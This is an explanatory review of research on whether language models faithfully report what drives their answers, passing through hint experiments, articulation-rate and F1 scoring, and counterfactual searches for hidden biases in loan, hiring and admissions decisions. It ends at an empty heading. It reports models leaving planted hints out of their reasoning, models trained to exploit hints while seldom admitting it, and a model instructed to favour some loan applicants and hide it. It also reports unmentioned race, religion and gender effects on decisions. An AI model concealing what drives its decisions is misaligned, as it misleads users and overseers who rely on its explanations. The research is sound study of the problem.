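# Can language models accurately report what drives their outputs, and how is this measured?

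## What it means for a model to report why it answered as it did

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to write one word or piece of a word at a time. People use these models to draft letters and code, and also to judge cases, such as whether an employee is likely to leave a company or whether a patient has heart disease. If a user asks why the model gave a particular judgment, it will nearly always produce a reason. That reason may not name what changed the answer, so researchers test this by experiment.

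*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the issue with two patients whose descriptions differ only in age. The model gives opposite answers about heart disease for the two patients, so age must account for the difference. If the model explains its first answer by citing the patient's chest pain and ECG but not age, the explanation sounds plausible, but a doctor who relied on it would wrongly expect the same answer for an otherwise identical patient of a different age.

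That omission is hypothetical, but Mayne and colleagues recorded a real one. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers on both sides it would follow a principle of taking no active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model swerved. Following the stated principle would mean continuing straight in both versions, so the principle can't fully explain the model's choices. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

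### Terms

A *driver* is a factor that, if changed while everything else was held fixed, would change the model's output or the probability of that output. Age is a driver in the heart disease example. A *counterfactual* is a changed version of an input, used to test whether the output also changes. The second patient description is a counterfactual. An *articulation* is the model's statement, in words or numbers, that a given factor influenced its output. Some papers call this "verbalisation".

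Articulations can come before or after a model's answer. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes first, and it can affect the answer because the model bases each new word on the words already there. A model writes an *after-the-fact explanation* when someone asks for one after the answer exists, so the explanation cannot have influenced that answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes both kinds of free text from highlight explanations, which mark the parts of the input that mattered most and usually come from a separate technique applied to the model.

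*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, and *plausibility* is how convincing it sounds. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, "I predicted heart disease because the file number is odd" sounds absurd, but it is faithful if the odd file number did drive the prediction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) observes that most studies measure plausibility, either by asking people for ratings or by comparing the model's explanation with one that a person wrote. An explanation can score high on either measure even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

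### Finding the driver without asking the model

To find out which factor affected a model's answer, researchers change the input or intervene inside the network. They cannot establish this by asking the model, because its reply is what they are testing.

The simplest change to the prompt is a single word. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a question about Jordan, who "stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report". The experimenter inserts "secretly" before "stayed" and asks again. If the model now picks a different answer, the added word caused the change, because the prompts are otherwise identical. If the answer stays the same, the word did not determine it, and an explanation that says it did would be wrong.

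Real experiments need more care than this, because models are erratic. The same prompt can yield different answers on different runs, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can be enough to change a prediction. One switched answer may be due to chance, or to the prompt being edited at all. Using many questions and a baseline helps to separate these explanations. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, ran 2,116 multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, or *cue*. The cue was an opening sentence in which a "domain expert" endorsed a wrong option. Three models chose that option about 22% of the time without the cue, so the cue's effect is only the 64 to 68 percentage points it added to that rate.

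Changing one factor at a time can also miss factors that work in combination. Mayne and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work, and let their counterfactuals differ from the original in up to two features. But when two features change together, we cannot tell from a switched answer which one was responsible.

The same logic applies to interventions inside the network. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record and overwrite. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) describes the standard procedure, activation patching. The researcher runs the model on "Paris is the capital of" and on "Rome is the capital of", copies one activation from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, that activation affects the output.

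Finding a trace of a factor inside the network is much weaker evidence. Activations can contain information that the model doesn't use, and an intervention can change the output for reasons unrelated to the factor. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found that manipulating a pattern of activity that tracked the cue very closely had a clear effect on the explanation. But a control pattern, fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels so that it carried no information about the cue, reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect.

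### Three steps and one ratio

To test whether models can report what drives their outputs, every study establishes what drives an output, gets a report from the model, and scores how well the two match.

The second and third steps vary more than the first. Some researchers ask for no further report and search the chain of thought the model has already written. Eftekharizadeh follows the answer with an open question, "Why did you choose (X)? Because". In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ask the model for numbers, such as how heavily it weighs ceiling height when choosing between two condos. The scoring method depends on the form of the report. For free text, a person or a second language model (a *judge model*) decides whether the text articulates the factor. For numbers, researchers can correlate the reported weights with those inferred from the model's choices.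 Mayne and colleagues score explanations indirectly, by checking whether they help another model predict the first model's answer on a counterfactual.

For yes-or-no scoring, the usual summary is the articulation rate:

**articulation rate = outputs that the factor changed *and* in which the model says the factor influenced it ÷ all outputs that the factor changed**

If a hint changes a model's answers to 200 questions, and the model credits the hint on 50 of them, the rate is 50 ÷ 200 = 25%.

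The ratio measures only one part of faithfulness. A model that credited every factor anyone asked about would score 100%, but its reports would be worthless. A study also needs to measure how often the model credits a factor that didn't affect its answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* defines a faithful explanation as one that mentions a factor if it changed the decision and leaves it out if it did not.

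### Can report and does report

A low articulation rate does not show that the model has no information about what drove its answer. A model might be able to identify a factor that influenced it and still leave it out, as people do when they find a reason irrelevant or embarrassing. Most work on chains of thought examines whether models mention such factors spontaneously. Plunkett and colleagues distinguish this from their own study, which examines how far models can report the factors when asked.

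When an explanation omits an influence, it is also unclear how the model produced that explanation. In three of the four models that Eftekharizadeh tested, the explanations credited the expert's sentence in at most 1.8% of items. The computation that produced the explanation may never have used the sentence, or it may have used the sentence without mentioning it. Both accounts fit the result equally well, and collecting more transcripts of the same kind can't show which is correct.

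Asking directly about a factor better tests whether a model can report it, but naming the factor also suggests the answer. The same problem arises with people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had 81 students memorise word pairs and later name a detergent. Some pairs, such as "ocean–moon", were meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide". On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target words from 10% to 20%. When the researchers asked openly why students had given their answers, almost none mentioned the pairs. Students wrote that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third agreed that the words had probably had an effect.

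Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this third had any special knowledge. They computed an "awareness ratio", a precursor of the articulation rate, which divides the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the pairs had influenced. Across eight target words it ranged from 0 to 244%. The ratio can exceed 100% because the denominator is only a difference between groups. On the average figures, 20 of 100 students who had learned a pair would give the target word, but 10 of them would have given it anyway, and nobody can tell which 10. The estimated number influenced is therefore 10, and if 15 of the 20 credit the pair, the ratio is 150%. Experiments on models have an advantage here because the experimenter can ask the same model the same question with and without the factor, and the model carries no memory from one run to the other.

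People may deny an influence even when asked about it directly. In another study by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. No shopper mentioned position, and virtually all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behavior by judging what would be a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, and that their reports are accurate when the real cause is plausible. An older experiment they cite, by the psychologist Norman Maier, supports this conclusion. Some of Maier's subjects saw a useless hint before the one that helped them solve a puzzle, and all of those subjects credited the useless hint.

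These studies do not show that people are generally wrong about their reasons, since Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected errors. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) looked at more ordinary decisions. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then rated how much each attribute had counted. Their ratings correlated with the weights inferred from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy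 did worse than the participants.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of attributes that anyone would regard as reasons, and told them beforehand to watch how they chose. In the stocking study, the factor was position on a display table, which nobody would consider a reason to prefer a stocking. How accurately people report depends heavily on which factor the researcher picks and how the researcher asks about it, and there is no reason to expect this to be less true of models.

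### Whether a model's explanation can be grounded at all

Some researchers hold that testing these reports for accuracy misunderstands what they are. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that when a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts, word by word, a text that suits the request. A true account of the mechanism would draw on the training data, parameters or activations involved in the first output. If the model cannot consult that information while writing the explanation, it is "theoretically impossible" for the explanation to reflect it. In Sarkar's view, asking for the answer and explanation in one prompt changes nothing, because the explanation still has no connection to the mechanism. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" and recommends that chatbots attach a disclaimer to them. Herrewijnen and colleagues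 adopt a milder form of the argument, calling it unlikely that self-explanations reflect genuine introspection.

When a model explains an earlier answer, the explanation is another run of the model, but that run uses the same parameters, reads the same prompt and, in ordinary use, has access to internal states stored from the earlier text. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tests whether a model can use those stored states. The experimenters altered a model's internal states during the first turn of a conversation, removed the alteration, and then asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The probability of a "yes" rose from about 0.8% to about 39.9%. So some information about earlier processing can reach a later answer, but how much does is an empirical question.

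Sarkar's standard is also higher than most of the studies require. To report a driver, a model only has to state correctly, for example, that its answer would have been different if the patient had been older, and anyone can check that claim by changing the age. The model does not have to describe its activations or parameters. Sarkar concedes that people's explanations of their own behaviour rarely mention neurons and still work well enough.

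The sceptics are still right that a model can name the right driver just by guessing the obvious one, as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects sometimes did. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore requires a description to be accurate and also to depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. Lindsey found that Anthropic's models have some ability to meet this standard, but that this ability is "highly unreliable". Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, judge reports case by case. They reject a model's account of how it wrote a creative text, but accept a model's correct inference of its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, as a minimal example of introspection. The experiments in *Verbalizable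 Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* may explain why the verdict differs between cases. Models appear to hold a small set of internal representations that they can report, amid much more processing that they cannot. If so, models can report some drivers truthfully but not others, and success with one is poor evidence about the next.

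## How often models admit to a hint that changed their answer

Many studies add a hint to a question, keep the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions that influence.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they built biases into prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging worked examples so that the positions of the correct options followed a pattern. The biases changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Models of that period, such as GPT-3.5, wrote an ordinary-looking argument for the option the prompt favoured.

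### From hint to score

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, took their questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on academic subjects. One question asks which culture of mound builders lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a hint, the model reasons step by step and answers A, "Mississippian", which is correct. The researchers then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, "Hohokam". If the model now answers B, the case meets their *switching condition*:

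**model(question) = A, and model(question + cue for B) = B**

The articulation rate covers only cases in which the cue changed the model's answer, so it excludes any in which the cue points to the answer the model had already given.

A judge model, GPT-4o, then reads the response from the second run, copies out any passages that count as evidence, and decides whether the response clearly attributes the choice of B over another option to the cue. Repeating the professor's view is not enough. One response passes because it identifies Mississippian as the best fit but explicitly defers to the professor's choice of Hohokam. Another fails because it presents a link between the Hohokam and temple mounds as fact and never mentions the professor. Researchers disagree about how strict the judge should be, and changing its instructions shifts all the rates.

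### Rates by cue and model

Chua and Evans compared seven ordinary chat models with three *reasoning models*. Developers train reasoning models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and these models write much longer chains of thought. All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025. The table gives the articulation rate for each cue. For the reasoning models, the figure in brackets is the share of answers that switched.

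| Cue | What the researchers add | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | QwQ-32B-Preview | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | A Stanford professor's opinion | 59% (18.7%) | 68% (8.1%) | 47% (15.4%) | 13% |
| Black squares | Worked examples with a black square beside each correct option, and a square beside one option of the real question | 25% (12.9%) | 35% (21.6%) | 17% (15.8%) | 4% |
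| White squares | The same, with white squares | 22% (8.2%) | 32% (14.4%) | 14% (13.0%) | 3% |
| Argument | A long argument for one option | 34% (10.5%) | 47% (13.8%) | 16% (19.1%) | 2% |
| Wrong example | The same question with a wrong answer, among the worked examples | 25% (9.5%) | 49% (21.8%) | 14% (15.4%) | 2% |
| Inserted answer | An answer the model did not give, written into its side of the conversation | 6% (9.2%) | 0% (2.2%) | 10% (25.0%) | 0% |
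| "Are you sure?" | The user doubts the model's first answer | 0% (4.5%) | 0% (30.9%) | 2% (7.2%) | 0% |

The reasoning models credit most cues far more often than the ordinary models do, and this is not because the cues sway them more. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, switched to the professor's answer at similar rates (18.7% and 15.3%), but R1 credited the professor in 59% of its switches, compared with 7% for V3.

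Telling the ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning did not significantly help, but training on R1's chains of thought did. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way credited the professor 48% of the time, compared with 8% for the standard Llama-3.3-70B.

Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary models learn to leave cues out because their training rewards whole responses that read well, while R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers. To check this, they asked GPT-4o to grade pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, where one response credited the cue and the other did not mention it. Excluding ties, GPT-4o preferred the response that did not mention the cue in 63 to 71% of pairs. This evidence is indirect because the researchers could not obtain the grading systems that developers had used in training and used GPT-4o instead.

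### Chance switches and false credit

An articulation rate can leave out a lot of information. For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with and without a cue, and 200 answers switch to the cued option when the cue is present. If the model credits the cue in 90 of those 200 cases, its articulation rate is 45%.

Some of the 200 may have switched by chance. When Chua and Evans added only the neutral words "Please answer this question:", between 1 and 4% of answers changed. If 30 of the switches in the example had nothing to do with the cue, the rate should be calculated from the other 170. It rises from 45% to 90 ÷ 170 = 53% if all 90 statements crediting the cue came from those 170. It falls to 60 ÷ 170 = 35% if the model wrongly credited the cue in all 30 chance switches, because only 60 of its statements are then true.

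This hardly matters for R1 and the professor cue, which changed 18.7% of R1's answers, compared with 1.3% for the neutral words. It matters much more for Gemini and the inserted answer, which changed only 2.2% of Gemini's answers, compared with 1.4% for the neutral words. Gemini's articulation rate of zero for that cue may therefore mean that there was little influence to report.

*CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, describes a set-up that limits how often a model switches to the hinted answer by chance. The hints all point to wrong answers, and the experimenters keep only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

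A second problem is false credit. The articulation rate is a form of *recall*, the share of real influences that the model reports. *Precision* is the share of its reports that are true. Suppose the model in the example also credits the cue in 240 answers that did not switch, because the cue pointed to the option it would have chosen anyway. It has now claimed an influence 330 times, and 90 of those claims are true, so precision is 90 ÷ 330 = 27%. The *F1 score* combines the two measures and is low if either of them is low:

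**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.27 × 0.45 ÷ (0.27 + 0.45) = 34%**

A model that credited the cue in a random 45% of its answers would have a precision of 20%, because 20% of all answers switched, and an F1 of 28%. The model in the example does only slightly better.

Chua and Evans describe precision in words, without a formula, but their description matches this calculation. Their example of a false positive is a model that says the professor made it change to B when it would have chosen B anyway. The correction reverses the order of their two best models on the professor cue. Gemini has the higher recall, at 68%, but its precision is only 24%. That precision implies that for each switch it rightly credited to the professor, it credited the professor about three more times without having switched. R1 has a precision of 63%, which gives it an F1 of 61%, compared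 with Gemini's 36%. For the ordinary models, an F1 of zero is often uninformative, because the researchers set precision to zero when a model had credited a cue no more than twice.

Some of the false positives may be true reports. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) found that in three families of open models, a hint raises the log-odds of the hinted answer by a roughly constant amount on average. The log-odds of an answer with probability p are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). For example, a rise of 2 would lift an option from 2% to 13%, or from 40% to 83%. The hint influences the model in both cases, but only the second is likely to appear as a switch. A hint towards the answer the model already favours also makes that answer more probable, so a model that reports being influenced by such a hint is partly right. Counting switches misses both kinds of influence.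 The rise in log-odds persisted even when the prompt said the source of the hint was inaccurate or warned the model not to trust it.

### Later studies and newer models

The best-known figures come from Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. By Young's account, they put six kinds of hint into questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chen and colleagues also studied models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded using the hints. Those models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

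Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (ones anyone can download), including some from early 2026. The hints always pointed to a wrong option and changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young's hints were blunter, the judge applied a broader criterion, and the model may have changed since the earlier study. Chua and Evans measured 59% for a model of the same name, using the professor cue. An articulation rate therefore describes a model under a particular set of hints and a particular judge, so rates from different studies can't be ranked against each other.

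Tests on newer models have moved away from exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and a cue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue may be in the user's message or in a tool return, which is text an outside program sends back to the model, such as email search results. It may be a plain summary of the user's views, or raw emails or browsing history from which the model must infer them.

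Gema and colleagues kept answers where the model took a side with the cue but had not committed to one without it, rather than requiring a switch from one answer to another. Between 43 and 58% of these answers followed the user's preference, depending on how the cue was delivered. The judge checked the chain of thought for a statement that the model was tailoring its answer to the user. All 15 models stated this more often when the cue was in the user's message than when the same text came from a tool, and more often for summaries than for raw material. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

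Chance can also distort these rates. Each preference has only two sides, so an answer can match the user's by coincidence, and such a match will usually count as unacknowledged. If tool returns influence a model less, coincidences make up a larger share of its matches and lower its rate for them. For this reason, Gema and colleagues also report the share of all cued answers that match the preference without acknowledging it. That share was higher for tool returns in every model, by 3 to 21 points, though coincidences can inflate it.

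### Why some cues get a mention

Chua and Evans found that models admitted most often to being influenced by a professor's opinion and least often to being influenced by the question "Are you sure?" They speculate that training makes some influences more acceptable to mention. A model can respectably cite an expert, but changing its answer because the user expressed doubt looks weak.

Their own data give this idea little support. The prompts with the argument or the wrong example told the model not to be swayed by the cue, or warned that the cue might be wrong, so a model that credits one of these cues is admitting that it did what the prompt cautioned against. The prompts with black squares had no such instruction. If acceptability governed the rates, models should credit the squares more often. But Gemini credited the squares in 35% of switches, compared with 47% for the argument and 49%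 for the wrong example, and R1 and QwQ did not clearly credit the squares more often than the other two cues.

Young's results support this. Models acknowledged a hint from "unauthorized access" to the answer key 79.4% of the time, a hint about what the automatic grader expected 77.7% of the time, and a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the unauthorized-access hint also included an instruction to use the information. Acceptability may have more effect on what the user sees. In a rough keyword search, Young found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the admission, but final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

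Models had low rates of admitting to hints about their own earlier answers in both studies. The lowest rate among Young's text hints, 35.5%, was for a claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. The two lowest rows in the table above also concern the model's own earlier answer. A professor's opinion is evidence about the question, so writing it down and weighing it can help a model reason its way to an answer. Chua and Evans suggest that training on correct answers encourages this. "Are you sure?" contains no evidence and names no option. It only prompts a second attempt, in which the model can discuss the subject without mentioning the hint. The "Are you sure?" results are also less reliable than the others, because Chua and Evans report two incompatible switch rates for Gemini, 30.9% and 0.0%.

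Models may also mention a hint mainly when it conflicts with their own reasoning. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most studies that plant hints use wrong ones, so they may overstate how often models mention influences that push them towards a good answer.

How often models admit to a cue also depends on its form and location, and the evidence for this is better controlled. Gema and colleagues kept the wording identical when they moved a cue from the user's message to a tool return, so the cue's content can't explain the drop in admissions. They also checked whether models admitted less often to cues in raw material because they hadn't understood them. Eleven of the models rated how clearly each cue revealed the preference, and at equal clarity the admission rate was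 still 13 to 14 points higher for summaries than for raw material. The researchers also tried instructing models to attribute each piece of information to its source. This narrowed the gap between message and tool in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, it did so mostly because they became less open about cues in the user's message.

Reasoning length explains much less. Reasoning models often write two to five times as much as ordinary ones, which gives them more room to mention a cue. But Gemini's chains of thought were longest for the inserted answer, a cue it never acknowledged. Among Young's models, OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the most and ranked tenth of 12 for acknowledgment, while GPT-OSS-120B wrote the second least and ranked second. More reasoning can still help a given model. Gema and colleagues found that at a higher effort setting,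 GPT-OSS-120B less often followed cues without mentioning them, but DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change.

Models may also have learned to mention these cues from their training data, since Chua had published similar ones in March 2024. To test this, Chua and Evans added two new variants, the professor and the white squares. The white squares gave rates only about three points below the black ones, but this is weak evidence against contamination because a model that had learned about black squares might recognise white ones. The professor cue is better evidence because it was new and had the highest rates of all.

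### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought isn't necessarily unfaithful because it omits the hint. It compresses a very large computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out, and what it includes can still be accurate. They tested three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed their answer, and then sampled many responses to each question. If the models omit the hint only because they can't include everything, some of the responses should mention it.

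When the hint was a professor's opinion, sampling more responses raised the chance that at least one mentioned it. Across 16 responses in which the model had switched its answer, that chance came close to 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. Extra responses made almost no difference when the hint was black squares or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Even the Gemma figure doesn't require frequent mentions, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses would reach 89% over 16 independent attempts.

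Zaman and Srivastava also found that a chain of thought can carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. The hint changes the reasoning, which then changes the answer, so the reasoning is not just a justification added after the decision. But readers still don't learn that the professor's opinion made the difference, and the articulation rate measures how often a chain of thought includes that information.

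### When models stop following hints

This test works only if hints change models' answers. If a better model ignores wrong hints, few answers switch, and a larger share of those switches are due to chance. The estimate also becomes less precise, since a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 200 switches and about 22 with 20. Anthropic has raised this problem about its own recent models, which no longer show the misbehaviour its earlier hint tests relied on, and has said this left it without a reliable measure.

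In some tests, hints still change many answers. They changed between 20 and 45% of answers in each model Young tested, and a model's ability did not predict how well it resisted them. DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 were equally accurate without hints, at about 87%, but hints changed R1's answer in 41% of runs and MiniMax's in 20%. Opinion questions, like those Gema and colleagues used, also avoid part of the problem because they have no correct answer for a capable model to stick to.

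Some developers now report other properties of the chain of thought, such as whether a model can control what it writes there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) found that current models have difficulty doing this. Researchers also measure whether an observer could detect an influence, even if the model never credits it. Gema and colleagues gave transcripts to a second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and asked it to rate how far each answer was tailored to the user. Its ratings scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the chain of thought to the prompt and answer raised that score by at most 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool.

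## Factors that go unmentioned in realistic decisions

When researchers plant a hint, they know what to look for in the model's reasoning. In ordinary use, whatever sways the model is already part of the case, such as an applicant's name or the tone of a letter. Researchers have to guess what that factor might be, write a second version of the case in which only that factor differs, and see whether the decision changes.

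In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 compare two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man (candidate A) and a 26-year-old woman (candidate B). Over 100 runs, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred candidate A, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in more than 80% of runs and age in more than 60%, but never gender.

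### Race and gender in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, varied the race and gender that a resume signals and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate. Without realistic detail in the prompt, interview rates barely differed between groups. They then added such detail, for example a description of Meta's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

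Keyword searches and a judge model found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning of three commercial models whose decisions differed by these factors. Karvonen and Marks also looked at Claude Sonnet 4, which developers had trained to reason at length. Its decision flipped on 63 resumes when the race or gender changed. Some of those flips were probably due to chance, but its reasoning didn't mention either factor for any of the 63, including those where the change caused the flip.

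The researchers also intervened on the activations of four open-weight models. To find the direction in which a model represents race, they averaged its activations over texts about people of each race and took the difference between the two averages. They found a direction for gender the same way. While the model read a resume, they moved its activations to the midpoint along both directions, changing nothing else. The gaps fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The same edit also reduced the gaps on anonymised resumes where the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network, so these models infer race from indirect clues and use it. But the researchers searched for mentions in commercial models and intervened on open ones, so they haven't shown both results in any single model.

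### Searching for factors nobody suspected

Race and gender are the first things anyone would test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the guessing as well. They look for what they call an unverbalized bias, which has to meet two conditions:

1. **Influence.** When two versions of an input differ in one concept, the model's decision flips significantly more often in one direction than in the other.
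2. **Omission.** Among the pairs where the decision flipped, the model cites the concept as a reason in at most 30%.

"Bias" here means any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. The search for such shifts has five steps:

1. The researchers sort a task's inputs into 10 clusters of similar texts and pick three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 inputs and proposes concepts that might sway a decision. It never sees the tested model's answers.
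2. For each concept, a smaller model rewrites the inputs in two versions, one that adds or strengthens the concept and one that removes or weakens it.
3. A judge model rejects concepts whose rewrites change too much else. It threw out 42% of them, including resume length, because a shorter resume also lists fewer achievements.
4. The tested model answers the original inputs. If it cites a concept in more than 30% of its answers, the researchers drop that concept.
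5. The tested model decides both versions of each input, starting with about 200 inputs and adding more in stages. The researchers drop concepts that it cites in more than 30% of the flipped pairs, and test the others for influence.

To test the search, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants and hide that preference. The search found the hidden preference in 34 of 40 set-ups. In another 40, the model was told to state its preference openly, and the search correctly excluded all of them.

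### What the search found

The researchers ran the search on seven models, using 1,336 resumes, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. It turned up 52 effects, which ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. Some of them were:

| Task | Model | Version the model favoured | Difference in acceptance rate (points) | Flips in which it cited the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
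| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 12B | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Admissions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |

In the religion example, the two versions of a loan application differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejected application and a minor one in the approved application, and it did not mention religion in either. In another pair, the applicant was a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. Claude suspected fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, reasoning that janitors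 earn far less. When the application described him as African American, Claude called the income strong and approved the loan.

Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group, which matches what Karvonen and Marks had found by hand. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but did not test this.

A single search can also miss factors. Five repeats of the loan search on Gemma 3 12B all found a gender effect, but only two found an ethnicity effect. The search also can't find a concept that o3 doesn't propose.

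### Most flips can be chance

McNemar's test, used here to test for influence, compares the number of flips in each direction and excludes pairs in which the decision stayed the same. Suppose a model decides 2,500 pairs of loan applications. It approves only the version with the concept in 180 pairs and only the version without it in 90.

**effect = (180 − 90) ÷ 2,500 = 3.6 percentage points**

**z = (180 − 90) ÷ √(180 + 90) = 90 ÷ 16.4 = 5.5**

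If the concept made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and z would land between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. A z of 5.5 would arise by chance less than once in ten million tests. Because a search tests many concepts, some would pass an ordinary test by luck, so the researchers divide the usual 5% error rate by the number of concepts. With 100 concepts, z has to reach about 3.5.

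The concept in this example clearly matters, but it doesn't explain most of the 270 flips. The models answered each version only once, with random sampling, so even two identical applications could have received different decisions. The 90 flips against the trend are probably due to chance, which should produce about as many in the other direction. That leaves roughly 90 flips for the concept to explain, and nobody can tell which ones they are.

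This makes any articulation rate computed over all the flips harder to interpret. A model whose reports were perfectly accurate, citing the concept in exactly the 90 cases where it made the difference, would score 90 ÷ 270 = 33%, just above the 30% threshold. A model that cited it in 80% of those cases would score 27%, and the search would classify the concept as unmentioned.

The published p-values can be used to estimate how much this affects the real results. For Claude and religion, they imply roughly 350 flips, with about 90 more in one direction than in the other. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of flips, or about 44. Depending on how many of those were cases where religion made the difference, Claude reported its influence anywhere from never to nearly half the time. The ethnicity result is much firmer. The p-values imply about 150 flips, again with a surplus of about 90, and Claude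 cited ethnicity in only two or three. Even if ethnicity made the difference in all of those, Claude reported its influence only about 3% of the time.

This problem affects planted cues less because they usually change far more answers than chance does. For realistic factors, researchers can address it by asking the model about each version many times, which takes more compute.

### Concepts the models did cite

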